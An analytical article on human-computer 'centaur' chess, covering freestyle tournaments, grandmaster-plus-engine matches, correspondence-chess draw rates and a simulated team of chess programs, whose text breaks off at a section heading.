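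One group can have a higher match rate than another and still have a larger average error, because match rate ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose a centaur plays the grader's top move 62 times in 100 and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on the other 38 moves. Its average error is 0.038 pawns per move. An engine that plays the top move only 58 times but loses an average of 0.08 pawns on the other 42 has a smaller average error, 0.034.

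Regan traced the shortfall to the CEGT matches, in which engines did much better on both error measures than in the other computer events. CEGT gave each engine two hours for its first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 or 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 or 30 seconds a move. Longer searches probably explain part of the engines' low error.

Freestyle entries may have matched Stockfish so often because teams that compared several engines tended to settle on moves that another engine would also prefer. Their opening preparation may also have led to sharp positions with only one good move, which are easier to match. Regan did not test either explanation.

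The top 100 places also reflect the best performances more than typical ones. If both groups' match rates followed a bell curve with the same spread, a split of 85 to 15 would mean the freestyle average was about 0.8 standard deviations higher. But the same split could also occur with identical averages if the freestyle scores were spread about 64% more widely. A mixed field of experts, novices and unattended engines might well produce a wider spread.

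Those unattended engines are a more serious problem for measuring synergy. Regan used the complete PAL/CSS events, so the freestyle group included many entries in which no person chose the moves, which would tend to hide any benefit of human choice. But freestyle entrants could all pick the strongest engine available, often Rybka, whereas computer championships set different programs against one another. The freestyle group could therefore have played better moves simply because it used better engines. A test of synergy would have to compare each centaur with its own engine on the same hardware.

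The first version of the study, from 2010, had a further bias. Regan graded the games with Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so they could have scored well simply because their moves matched those of a later version of their own engine. The economist Tyler Cowen had seen similar Rybka-based rankings when he wrote about freestyle chess in *Average Is Over*.

Regan also measured the games with Stockfish 4, which the teams could not have used because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed when they were playing. The freestyle entries still led on match rate, so agreement with Rybka cannot be the whole explanation. They also kept that lead when Regan added engines from the following five years. On the error measures, the freestyle entries then took close to their proportional share of the top places. The scaled figures are provisional because Regan designed the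 scaling for Rybka, and Stockfish's evaluations of the same positions run 50–60% higher.

### Did chess strength matter?

Nielsen's success was not unusual for someone of his playing strength. He was rated 2698 after 42 games in the organisers' freestyle ratings of July 2007, reproduced by Nickel. The grandmasters Tony Kosten and Petr Hába were both rated 2560, so Nielsen would be expected to score about 69 points in 100 games against either. Anson Williams, who led the team that won the seventh event, had no rating in ordinary chess.

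In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), the management researchers Krakowski, Luger and Raisch tested the pattern on a larger scale. They collected games from centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017, including the PAL/CSS events, and identified 112 entrants who belonged to FIDE. They then compared these players' results across 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 games between engines that the entrants had selected and tuned. Their statistical model estimated how each player's rating affected the chances of a win, draw or loss, allowing for factors such as the opponent's rating, piece colour and the time limit.

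In ordinary chess, a rating advantage of 183 points (one standard deviation) raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, the player's ordinary chess rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning, and the same 183-point advantage changed the chance of losing by about two percentage points (0.01 per rating point).

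A player's earlier results in centaur chess were a better predictor. A one-standard-deviation increase in a score based on those results raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. This score had no clear relation to ordinary chess strength. Krakowski and colleagues concluded that a new skill had replaced the old one: choosing and tuning engines, building opening databases, and knowing when and how to work with the machine. They linked this skill to creativity and data science.

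Ratings do not seem to have stopped mattering only because strong players lost interest. The main findings held when Krakowski and colleagues looked only at 2005 to 2008. The average rating of centaur entrants fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014, but in 2005 it was close to the 2487 average in the ordinary games.

The study may have exaggerated the result because it classified games by type of tournament, and so apparently counted PAL/CSS entries that ran automatically as centaurs. A person's chess rating cannot affect moves the person does not choose. If many of the 905 centaur games included such entries, the study would underestimate how much chess skill helped people who did intervene.

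The new skill is also hard to separate from equipment. The model included the number of people in a team and, in some versions, the engine's rating, but not the number of processors or the quality of the opening book. An entrant with a fast computer and a good book would have kept doing well without making better decisions during the game. The researchers also compared centaurs only with one another, not with their engines playing alone. A persistent skill at centaur chess is therefore compatible with negative synergy, if the best centaurs were those who spoiled the fewest engine moves.

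The researchers' evidence on what the skill consisted of is even weaker. They found background information on 12 of the 20 winners of centaur and engine tournaments. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1994. But the study gives no comparable figures for the entrants who lost, and people who ran chess engines against one another as a hobby may have been computer specialists whether they won or not.

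## Centaurs against engines alone, 2014 to 2017

Krakowski and colleagues compared centaurs only with other centaurs. The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allows a comparison with engines, because before each round entrants could choose either to enter their moves by hand, as centaurs, or to let an engine play automatically using an opening book they had prepared. Thirty invited players competed on the InfinityChess server between 4 February and 11 April. Each played all the others once, with 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, for a prize fund of $20,000.

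Anson Williams, who had led the winning team in the seventh PAL/CSS event, also won the Freestyle Battle 2014, playing with three helpers as Intagrand. The team scored 20½ points out of 29, according to the final table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alvin Alcala, a Filipino engineer who worked alone as Maximus, finished a point behind.

### The score after 18 rounds

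Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted the games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds. Centaurs led 53½–42½, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. Nickel directed the tournament and had promoted freestyle chess since 2005. Sixteen entrants always played as centaurs, and nine more usually did but left an engine to play when they had other obligations. Three mostly ran engines, and two only ran engines.

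That is 0.557 points a game. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating gap:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40 points

The standard deviation of a single game's result was 0.305 points, so the standard error of the average over 96 games is 0.305/√96, or 0.031. The 95% interval for the centaurs' score runs from 0.496 to 0.618, or a rating advantage between −3 and +84 points, which just includes zero. The final table lists only each entrant's total and does not separate the two kinds of game. If the centaurs had scored at the same rate in the last 11 rounds, their lead would have grown to a little over two standard errors.

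Centaurs also had some luck with the colours, since they played White in 54 of the 96 games.

| Centaur's colour | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

With equal numbers of games as White and Black, the same percentages would give a score of 54.4%. This lowers the estimated advantage to about 31 points, with an interval from −9 to +72.

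Nickel concluded that centaurs gained mainly by exploiting the first move, and that their edge almost vanished when the opening gave them no advantage. White usually scores about 55% in serious chess between equals, so the centaurs did much better than normal with White and about as well as normal with Black. But the engines also did well with White, scoring 56%. An equal centaur edge with both colours would fit the table just as well if White's advantage in these games was more than twice its usual size. The opening explanation is more natural, but 96 games are too few to establish it.

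One of Alcala's wins shows how a person could get an advantage from the opening. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) prints the game with his notes. His opponent, Akhtar, was an engine playing automatically, and another centaur had beaten its French Defence in the fifth round. Alcala aimed for the same line. He chose an early pawn advance that closes the centre because he thought engines do not normally understand such structures. Akhtar followed the earlier game until move 15. Alcala then gave up a queenside pawn to keep Black's pieces tied up. He spent more than twenty moves improving the positions of his own pieces before breaking through on the kingside, and he gave checkmate on move 86.

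Much of this human contribution came before the game, when Alcala recognised that Akhtar would probably repeat itself. An operator could have prevented this by changing Akhtar's opening book between rounds. Alcala also had strong hardware, including rented machines with 16 and 24 processor cores, so his plan may not have been the only reason he won.

### Results by engine

The engines did not all fare equally badly.

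| Engine playing alone | Games against centaurs | Wins | Draws | Losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 44% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 31% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Zorchamp, the 2006 freestyle champion, paid for Cryptic, a private engine. Two participants from Abu Dhabi ran it, one on a machine with two 20-core processors. Most of the field used ordinary PCs with four or six cores, usually two PCs at a time. Nickel thought the superior hardware probably explained Cryptic's good results in engine tournaments, and expected the engine to do even better with improved opening books.

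Centaurs scored 38½ out of 66 against the other three engines, an advantage of about 58 rating points and slightly more than two standard errors above an even score. Their even result against Cryptic has a margin of error of about 65 rating points either way, so it does not show that Cryptic was harder to beat than the others.

The engine side also included games that centaurs had left to a machine because they were busy. These players may not have prepared the engine or its opening book for automatic play as carefully as a regular engine operator would. If so, part of the centaurs' lead came from playing poorly prepared engines. In the final of the sixth PAL/CSS event in 2007, centaurs had scored the equivalent of about 70 points above engines, but over only 25 games, so the apparent decline since then could be chance.

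### What people added and what they cost

Several of the contributions Nickel listed were familiar from earlier centaur play: comparing engines, setting an engine to show one best move or several, and choosing between moves it rated equal. He thought comparing engines had mattered less between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka was far ahead of its rivals. He also credited people with deciding how long to spend on a move and with choosing promising plans for the middlegame and endgame, often as early as the opening. A centaur who recognised the opposing engine could aim for positions it handled badly.

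People also slowed the machine down. A centaur needs time to enter lines, read the output and operate the program, and a team needs time to agree. An engine playing alone can make 20 book moves instantly and gain five minutes from the 15-second increments. It also searches while the opponent thinks, which programmers call pondering, and may have a deeply analysed reply ready if the opponent makes the expected move. Because nobody interrupts this search, it sometimes finds a key move that a centaur busy with another line would have overlooked.

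The value of guiding an engine is clearest in a game where the player failed to do it. Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller in the ninth round, could have won with a queen check on move 34, but the win required a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Several engines rated the check and a simplifying rook move as roughly equal. Günes trusted them and played the rook move, which led to a drawn ending. Fuller said afterwards that Komodo had shown him the strength of the check during the three and a half minutes Günes spent on his move.

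In later tests on a four-core computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, Komodo about seven, Deep Fritz eleven and Houdini 80. But when the testers entered the check and the next few obvious moves themselves, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice within half a minute. A person curious enough to play the line out on the board would probably have found the win in time. Günes had the tools to do this, and an engine running alone on his computer might also have missed the win.

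Better hardware was making such chances rarer. Nickel observed that ordinary four-core machines now handled many positions, especially endgames, that a slower computer would once have misplayed. About 67% of all games were drawn, as were 72.5% of games between two centaurs.

### Mouse slips and mistyped moves

With so many draws, a single accident could change an entrant's place. Juan Molina, who finished sixth as Ozymandias, searched the games for such accidents. His *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) lists five games in which an error clearly changed the result and ten more in which one side was better but not necessarily winning.

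In seven of the fifteen games, someone released the mouse on the wrong square or entered the wrong move. One player put his queen on g4 instead of capturing on h4 and lost a game he should have drawn. Another missed a draw by repetition because he gave check from a1 instead of b1. A third entered a queen move that allowed mate. One entrant, Sunnytown, resigned two games that were not clearly lost, one of them in time trouble after wrongly assuming a blunder. Another lost an ending that the tablebases list as a draw.

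Molina attributed two of the fifteen games to engine bugs. In a third game, a Stockfish engine made a terrible pawn move just after leaving its opening book, and nobody could reproduce the move afterwards.

By a rough calculation, mouse slips lowered the centaurs' average score by only 0.005 points a game, equivalent to three to four rating points. The tournament had 435 scheduled games and therefore 870 player places, of which centaurs filled about 83%, or 720. Their seven slips amount to about one per hundred places, and the calculation assumes that each slip lost half a point.

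The effect on individual places was larger. When Molina excluded the affected games or corrected their results, MiG29 moved from fifth to third in estimated performance, and the two leaders were only 20 and 30 rating points ahead of him. Molina estimated that about 95% of the chess deserved the praise it had received for quality, and that the other 5% markedly affected the standings.

### Grandmasters with a 2008 engine

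In the Freestyle Battle, the centaurs and the engines they met often used different software and hardware. A match in California on 19 July 2014 used engines chosen in advance. The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, with help from Rybka 3, released in 2008, played four games against Stockfish 5, which played alone. The time limit was 45 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move. Stockfish had no opening book, and Naroditsky could move the pieces around on his computer and consult Rybka whenever he liked.

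*Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) describes four games that Naroditsky, a grandmaster, played against Stockfish with Rybka's help. They lost three and drew one, scoring half a point. The article gives ratings of about 3050 for Rybka and 3290 for Stockfish. With that 240-point gap, Rybka's expected score alone was 1/(1 + 10^0.6), or 0.20 points a game, for a total of 0.8 points over four games.

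The shortfall of 0.3 points is too small to show that he made Rybka play worse, since one more draw would have put the pair above the prediction. But he plainly did not make up the difference between the engines. He had expected to lose the match but was still surprised, because he had been almost sure that he and Rybka would be hard to beat.

In the second game, Naroditsky rejected Rybka's advice once, correctly, and followed it once, disastrously. Playing Black, he chose a cramped, closed opening to minimize tactics. On move 16, after White captured a pawn on a5, Rybka at first strongly recommended taking a pawn on c5 instead of recapturing. Naroditsky recaptured because he did not want to open the position. His later analysis showed that Rybka's capture would have left Black a pawn down with another weak pawn to defend.

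He then held the position for forty moves. By move 56 he was exhausted, although he still had plenty of time. Rybka's evaluation had just begun to favor White slightly, and he instantly played the h-pawn advance that it briefly ranked first. This let White push the g-pawn. Black's knight jumped to g3, where Stockfish exchanged it, and the black pawn left on that square soon fell. Black's remaining knight and bishop had no useful moves, and Naroditsky resigned eleven moves later. He thought that a waiting move with the queen would probably have drawn, and that he would never have advanced the pawn if he had considered the position himself.

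Ignoring Rybka could hurt him just as much. In the third game he rejected its correct suggestion to exchange knights on move 15 because he did not want to open a file near his king. He retreated his knight instead, Stockfish broke open the centre, and his roughly equal position became bad. In the first game he followed Rybka's advice and lost an important pawn, then lost faith in it and later refused a sensible pawn exchange that would have given him some counterplay. Although he could beat most people without help, he had no reliable way to tell when Rybka was wrong about a position.

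Naroditsky's only half point came in the fourth game, when he chose the King's Indian Defence against Rybka's recommendation. He knew the opening well, and it often leads to a closed centre. Stockfish allowed an exchange that damaged his pawns but left White with no way through on the queenside. It still rated White's position as clearly better while both sides moved back and forth for some fifty moves, until the rules made the game a draw. Naroditsky later regretted also closing the kingside, where he might have been able to play for a win.

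### Nakamura's two games with Rybka

Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-ranked player, repeated the experiment on 23 August. He had Rybka's help in the first two games. In the other two he played White without help, and Stockfish began with a pawn missing. The organiser, posting as Nitro in *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23*, wrote that Rybka ran on a 2008 MacBook and the latest version of Stockfish on an eight-core Mac Pro.

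Klein's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* reports that Stockfish won each half of the match 1½–½. Nakamura lost two games, both because he pressed for a win when he could have accepted a draw. Those games lasted 147 and 97 moves, and the whole match took more than ten hours.

Together, the two grandmasters scored one point from six games with Rybka. Based on the published ratings, Rybka alone would have been expected to score 1.2. This may be too high, because the organiser described the first two games as having the same conditions as Naroditsky's match, so Rybka was probably on the slower computer both times, and Nakamura also faced a newer Stockfish. If the true rating gap was 400 points instead of 240, Rybka alone would have been expected to score 0.55, and the grandmasters would have helped a little. The six results are compatible with the grandmasters having helped or hurt Rybka modestly,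 but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a grandmaster could lift a weaker engine to the level of a much stronger one.

### The 2017 Ultimate Challenge

By 2017, centaurs and engines alone were getting almost indistinguishable results. InfinityChess held its Ultimate Challenge from 21 April to 20 May, again with $20,000 in prizes and a choice of playing mode in each round. The engine Zor came first. The best centaur was the German correspondence player Roland del Rio, who played as Thomas A. Anderson and came third.

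Molina, writing as Ozymandias in *$20,000 ICUC*, noted that another entrant, Soloman, had tied with Zor on points. In the same discussion, Anderson wrote that he was third only because of the tie-break. His first-round opponent had left the tournament right after that round, which hurt Anderson's tie-break score and, he thought, might have cost him thousands of dollars.

Late in the event, Molina, again as Ozymandias, published a table of everyone's results in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. He had changed some wins to draws where a slip or a lost connection had decided a game that was not clearly won. In the table, Zor and Soloman, who both played as engines throughout, each have three wins and 17 draws from 20 games. Anderson and two other leading centaurs, Patrik Schoupal and Deepthroat, each have two wins and 18 draws, half a point less. With 90% draws, the difference between two evenly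 matched entrants' scores over 20 games has a standard error of one point, twice the engines' lead.

Some of the wins were weak evidence of who chose better moves. Zor was the only leading entrant to have met two opponents rated more than 200 points lower. The second of them, playing Black, repeated a losing line from four rounds earlier up to move 26. Molina also objected that the organisers had changed the tie-break during the tournament. The new version left each entrant's two lowest-scoring opponents out of the sum of opponents' scores, which helped Zor. The organisers called the change a clarification of the rules.

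Molina's own later calculation, which measured performance differently, reversed the order, putting two centaurs first and Soloman only 17th. He still believed that centaurs played better than engines, but called the gap negligible and said that playing as a centaur had become more a matter of style than strength.

His table, unlike the final standings, also allows a comparison of the same entrants in both modes. Their hardware and opening books probably changed less between modes than they differed between entrants. The nine entrants who played at least four games in each mode scored 47½ out of 94 (50.5%) as centaurs and 43½ out of 84 (51.8%) as engines. Molina's performance ratings, which allow for the strength of the opposition, were higher in centaur mode for four of the nine and lower for five, with an average difference of zero.

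That average has a margin of error of nearly 40 points either way, so the advantage could still have been as large as in 2014. Entrants also had reasons for switching modes. CoffeeOne, for example, played mainly as a centaur for a time after losing to Zor. Molina also checked the original game files and found eight games labelled with the wrong mode. He says the organisers then deleted all the labels from their database instead of correcting them, which would make the comparison hard to repeat.

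The players disagreed about whether a person still contributed anything. Schoupal, one of the most successful centaurs in both 2014 and 2017, wrote that a human could no longer suggest anything the engines did not already see, and that he might stop playing. Anderson, in *$20,000 ICUC*, said one of his main pleasures was still watching the games of Schoupal and a few others, where he found good moves and plans that were not an engine's first choice.

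Both could be right, because a centaur could improve on the engine's choice several times in a game and still get the same half point as someone who let the engine play alone. Nelson Hernandez, a member of the team that won in 2014, pointed out that if chess is a draw with best play, nobody can win unless an opponent makes a losing mistake. Thomas Zipproth, who built an opening book called Cerebellum, thought that such mistakes now came mostly from bad opening books and a small group of weak entrants. In his experience, calculation could solve almost every difficult opening position except for some very closed ones, fortresses and a few misjudged endgames. Otherwise, mouse slips and lost connections would decide the final standings.

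## Correspondence chess with engines and months to think

Correspondence players usually get 50 days for every ten moves, whereas freestyle players had an hour or two for a whole game. A correspondence championship final can last three years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), founded in 1951, now runs most of its events on a web server. Sponsored freestyle events were held between 2005 and 2017, but correspondence championships with engines have continued throughout, which makes them the longest-running form of centaur play. The rules in ICCF (2026) require every rated event to allow computers.

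The human contribution should have lasted longest in correspondence chess, because players have months to think. But almost all top-level games are now drawn, so it is hard to tell whether it has.

### Decisive games in five world championship finals

Correspondence finals used to have clear winners. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner won the fifth, in the 1960s, by three points, with 12 more wins than losses. Even in the final that began in 2009, when engines were stronger than any person, about a quarter of the games had a winner.

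| Final | Played | Games finished | Decisive games | Decided by something other than play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 35 (26%) | 3 defaults |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 13 (10%) | None recorded |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 17 (13%) | Probably most of one player's 13 losses, and a clerical error |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 10 (7%) | All 10, after a player's death |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | About 57 of 105 | 0 | – |

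The first two rows come from the crosstables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. The apparent rise in the 32nd final comes mostly from Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of his 16 games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that he seems to have forfeited nearly all of those 13, since they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. The other 120 games produced four wins. One was due to a clerical error, and The Spectator's columnist counted only one as an ordinary win, without explaining the other two.

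*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, who had won the 29th final. The ten opponents whose games with him were unfinished shared the title. The other six had already drawn with him and finished half a point behind. The federation has since changed its rules so that a player's unfinished games normally go to adjudication if the player dies.

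The 34th final began with only 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. According to the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), 54% of its games had finished by 23 August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws". The unfinished games may be the more contested ones, so the final could still have a winner. Even the 126 draws in the 33rd final are compatible with a true decisive-game rate of up to about 2.4%.

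The average rating of the finalists does not seem to have risen. The 29th final was in category 13 on the federation's scale of average ratings, and the 32nd was in category 11. About 95% of games between the federation's top-rated players are drawn. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, attributes the draws mainly to engines, which make it very hard to gain an advantage when both sides play nearly optimal moves.

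### What Edwards contributed

Edwards and three other players each finished the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. The Sonneborn–Berger tie-break, which adds the scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with, decided the title. Edwards had 68.25 and the other three had 68. All four had beaten Bock. Edwards's other win, in the game with the clerical error, was against an opponent who finished with 8 points, while the other three each got their second win against an opponent who finished with 7½. This accounts for the whole difference in their tie-break scores.

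His title is therefore poor evidence of what he added to his engines, but he described his method in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (*American Chess Magazine*, 2023). He chose the openings and long-term plans, and the engines tested them. He used two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. With White he looked for fixed pawn structures, where he could manoeuvre for a long time without giving the opponent a forced route to a draw. He did much less with Black. In the three games with Black that he published from the final, his opponents chose lines in which, he wrote, the computer could easily find the draw.

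In his main attempt to win the final by planning, Edwards played a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to get Black to advance the b-pawn to b3. He believed he could then bring his king to safety, double his rooks on the g-file and break through. Engines gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation however deeply they searched, but he still ran them for five days or more on every move.

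The pawn reached b5 on move 71. Edwards thought he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He opened the position instead and drew. The engines may have missed a winning plan, or they may have rated a dozen moves equally because they all led to a draw. Edwards credited Osipov's defence to human play as well.

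He had more success in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards had prepared a bishop move, 12.Bd3, that seems to lose a knight, but at the end of the line White can sacrifice the bishop on h7 and win by force. Edwards had written a book about this kind of sacrifice. His engines rejected 12.Bd3 for days, but confirmed that it worked once he made them start from the position after the sacrifice. The two amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle tournament had used the same technique to get past an engine's search horizon.

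Edwards sounded less confident in his 2023 paper than in the magazine, where he wrote that computers were "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves". In the paper he wrote that the win over Lobanov belonged to a period that neural-network engines had ended, and that long manoeuvres in fixed structures might be the main human hope left. He called correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine, arguing that most professions have counterparts to its databases and engines. He expected accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers, among others, to come under stress within a decade.

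Edwards did not discuss one limit of the comparison. Once both sides in a chess game play well enough to draw, playing better does not change the result, whereas a doctor who improves on a good diagnosis can still help the patient.

### Would more computing do the same?

Edwards dismissed the idea that anyone could draw with correspondence masters by running Stockfish on a laptop. In his view, the draws also reflect the masters' skill at working with engines and the enormous time they put in. Jef Kaan, a participant in the TalkChess discussion *Purpose of correspondence chess in modern era*, agreed that choosing a move takes a lot of human judgement but doubted that this helps to beat Stockfish. Other sceptics argue that the effort would be better spent on faster computers.

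Part of the disagreement is about how much an engine gains from extra time. Alex Relyea, in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, argued that engines play little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, whereas people can improve with the extra time. If so, a longer search from the same position will not replace a person who chooses other positions for the engine to search. But a program could also choose them, by playing out each of a dozen candidate moves and restarting the search from the later positions. Edwards's examples show him improving on engines left to search from one position, but they don't show him improving on a program like this.

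Some of his evidence favours the sceptics. He attributed Russia's poor result in the Correspondence Olympiad, the team championship, mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. He partly attributed his win over Lobanov, his best example of human insight, to the same cause. But in the 33rd final, which began after the sanctions of 2022, three Russians were among the ten champions and none of them lost a game, so weaker hardware, if they had it, was good enough for a draw.

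Lower-rated correspondence players draw far less often than the elite. Glickman examined 149,731 games from 2016 to 2022 in which the players' ratings differed by 50 points, and found that the odds of a draw rose steadily with their average rating before levelling off slightly at the top. Something other than access to a free engine must separate these players. It could be judgement, hardware, diligence, or how much they use engines.

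A direct test of whether people still add something would be to enter an engine in a strong tournament, with the same hardware and thinking time as its opponents, and have someone submit its first-choice move every time. Its opening book would need to be fixed in advance, so that nobody could adapt it to particular opponents. If people do add something, they should outscore the engine in their games against it.

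Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Since 2026 the ICCF has also explicitly barred members from holding more than one account, whether run by hand or automatically, so a player could not secretly enter an engine alongside their own entry for comparison.

### Why draws hide skill

Even that test would probably fail from the normal starting position. Glickman's model, which the ICCF adopted for its ratings in 2023, helps to explain why. Let m be the average strength of two players and d the gap between them. Ignoring the advantage of moving first, the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for the stronger player are in the proportions

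e^(d/2) : e^(β₀ + β₁m) : e^(−d/2)

The constant β₀ sets the general frequency of draws, and β₁ sets how fast draws increase with strength. When β₁ is positive, the middle term grows as both players improve, so wins and losses both become rarer while their ratio stays at e^d.

Suppose a centaur wins three games against engines for every one it loses. If 26% of games are decisive, as in the 24th final, it scores 56.5%. If only 2% are, it scores 50.5%. Showing that the score is above 50% by two standard errors takes about 58 games in the first case and about 800 in the second, which is as many as one player would play in 50 championship finals.

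All-draw finals are therefore not evidence that people contribute nothing. They do show that any contribution has stopped affecting results between well-equipped opponents.

A better rating formula can recover only a little of the missing information. In Glickman's model, a draw between equals is slight evidence that both are strong, but this evidence disappears as draws become certain. Grading the moves with an engine would not help much either. In the game against Osipov, an engine would have given a dozen different moves the same mark.

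### Scoring draws and imposing openings

The ICCF's rules normally require a plus score, meaning more wins than losses, for a prize or title, so an all-draw final would seem to leave nobody eligible. The ICCF suspended this requirement for events that use an optional new tie-break, the prediction criterion (ICCF, 2025). Within a set range of moves, each player must guess the opponent's reply and commit to a move in response. A correct guess earns a point, provided the opponent accepts the proposed continuation. The player with more points at the end of a drawn game wins that game's tie-break, and Black wins it if the points are equal.

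The Janko Bohak Memorial used this system, according to the German correspondence chess federation's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (BdF, 2025). The system rewards players for being hard to predict as well as for predicting well. A player could gain an edge by avoiding the engine's first choice when several moves are equally good, but so could a program that chose among those moves at random.

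Another system scores draws by material. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) announced a trial starting on 15 November 2025, with 13 titled players and 78 games. Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, devised the scoring and donated $2,000 in prize money. A win counts 5–0. A draw counts 3–1 for the side with more material in the final position, or 2–2 if material is equal or the game ends before move 31. The trial uses these points only to break ties in the ordinary score.

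The grandmasters Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland had already used the system in a 2024 match. ChessBase's *Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland to play match with unique scoring system* cites stalemate as a case where an even split seems unfair to the player with more material. One reader of Nickel's announcement objected that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Rutar expected White to avoid lifeless openings, because a 2–2 draw would be a success for Black.

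Material scoring could reveal differences that ordinary scores do not show, but it would also change the task. Engines normally search for a win or a safe draw, not for a draw with an extra pawn. A person who directed the engine towards the new goal might do well until someone adapted an engine to it.

Imposed openings are meant to reduce draws without changing the usual aim of the game. The Top Chess Engine Championship, an engine-only contest, starts games from risky, unbalanced positions for this reason. In the TalkChess thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), Kaan described a similar ICCF tournament for players rated around 2500, and a participant, Harvey Williamson, looked forward to far fewer draws. The openings have to be chosen carefully, because a position that White always wins distinguishes the players no better than one that is always drawn. Each pair of players also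 needs to play both sides of an opening, or the assignment of colours could decide the result.

Neither Rutar's trial nor the one with imposed openings appears to have published results by early December 2026, and neither seems to include an engine playing alone.

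## A simulated team of a human-like program and a strong engine

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) replaced the human member of the team with a program. This let them replay the same openings against the same opponent and change only how the team chose its moves, a controlled comparison that the freestyle and correspondence events lacked.

Maia, a version of AlphaZero that learns from human games, stood in for the human player. It predicts the move a player of a certain strength would make in a given position, including mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that it did this much more accurately than ordinary engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein used the version that imitates strong club players, rated about 1900. They paired it with Leela, which had learned entirely from games against itself.

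Both programs played without search, choosing the move their networks ranked highest. This kept Maia human-like and made Leela much weaker than in normal use. The experimenters could then vary Leela's strength by switching networks.

The team played against Stockfish. When Maia and Leela chose the same move, the team played it. When they differed, a third program, called the manager, picked one of the two moves, choosing at random if it had no preference. Each team played 1,000 games, one as each colour from each of 500 opening positions. A team's score was its average points per game, and it achieved synergy if that was higher than the better partner's score when playing alone.

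### Three managers

The expert manager was a separate copy of Stockfish. It picked whichever of the two proposed moves it rated higher. Shoresh and Loewenstein varied its strength by setting its search depth to 1, 3, 5 or 15 plies.

The trained manager was a neural network that started with no knowledge of chess. Whenever Maia and Leela chose different moves in a training game, the experimenters played the game to the end twice, once from each move, with the current version of the manager making all the later choices. They used the results to train the next version, and repeated the process. The network's input didn't include the two proposed moves, so it had to learn from the position alone whether to back Maia or Leela, rather than learn to judge moves.

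The oracle manager was a benchmark that no real team could use. At each disagreement, it played out both moves against the actual opponent, with the better partner making all the team's later moves, and picked the move that led to the better result. A perfect oracle would also try every way of mixing the partners' later moves, so this one gives only a lower limit on what perfect choices could achieve.

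### Results with near-equal partners

In the first experiment, Leela was slightly weaker than Maia, and their opponent was Stockfish 11 searching one ply deep. The last column of the table shows the scores converted into rating differences with the Elo formula.

| Who chose the moves | Score | Rating points compared with Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 | 0 |
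| Team with expert manager, 1 ply | 0.478 | +55 |
| Team with expert manager, best result | 0.501 | +71 |
| Team with trained manager | 0.544 | +101 |
| Team with oracle manager | 0.799 | +311 |

Choosing at random between Leela's and Maia's moves gave a score between theirs, so mixing the moves did not help by itself. All the other managers achieved synergy. The trained manager was about three standard errors ahead of the one-ply expert, but only about two ahead of the best expert result. It had also trained against Stockfish, the opponent used in the test, so it may have learned Stockfish's weaknesses as well as those of its own team.

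The oracle's score suggests that the other managers missed most of the possible gain, but part of its lead comes from knowing how playouts end. Suppose Maia and Leela were equally good in every position, and each playout had an independent 40% chance of a win, with no draws. The chance of at least one win in two playouts would be 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the players always made the same move in the same position, the oracle could follow a winning playout to the end. Another disagreement would add a third playout and raise the chance to 78%. Real playouts are not independent, since a lost position tends to stay lost, but the example shows how the oracle could do well even if neither partner had any special strength. Running the oracle on a team of two similar Leela networks would show how much of the 311 points came from knowing the outcomes.

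### Why a stronger expert hardly helped

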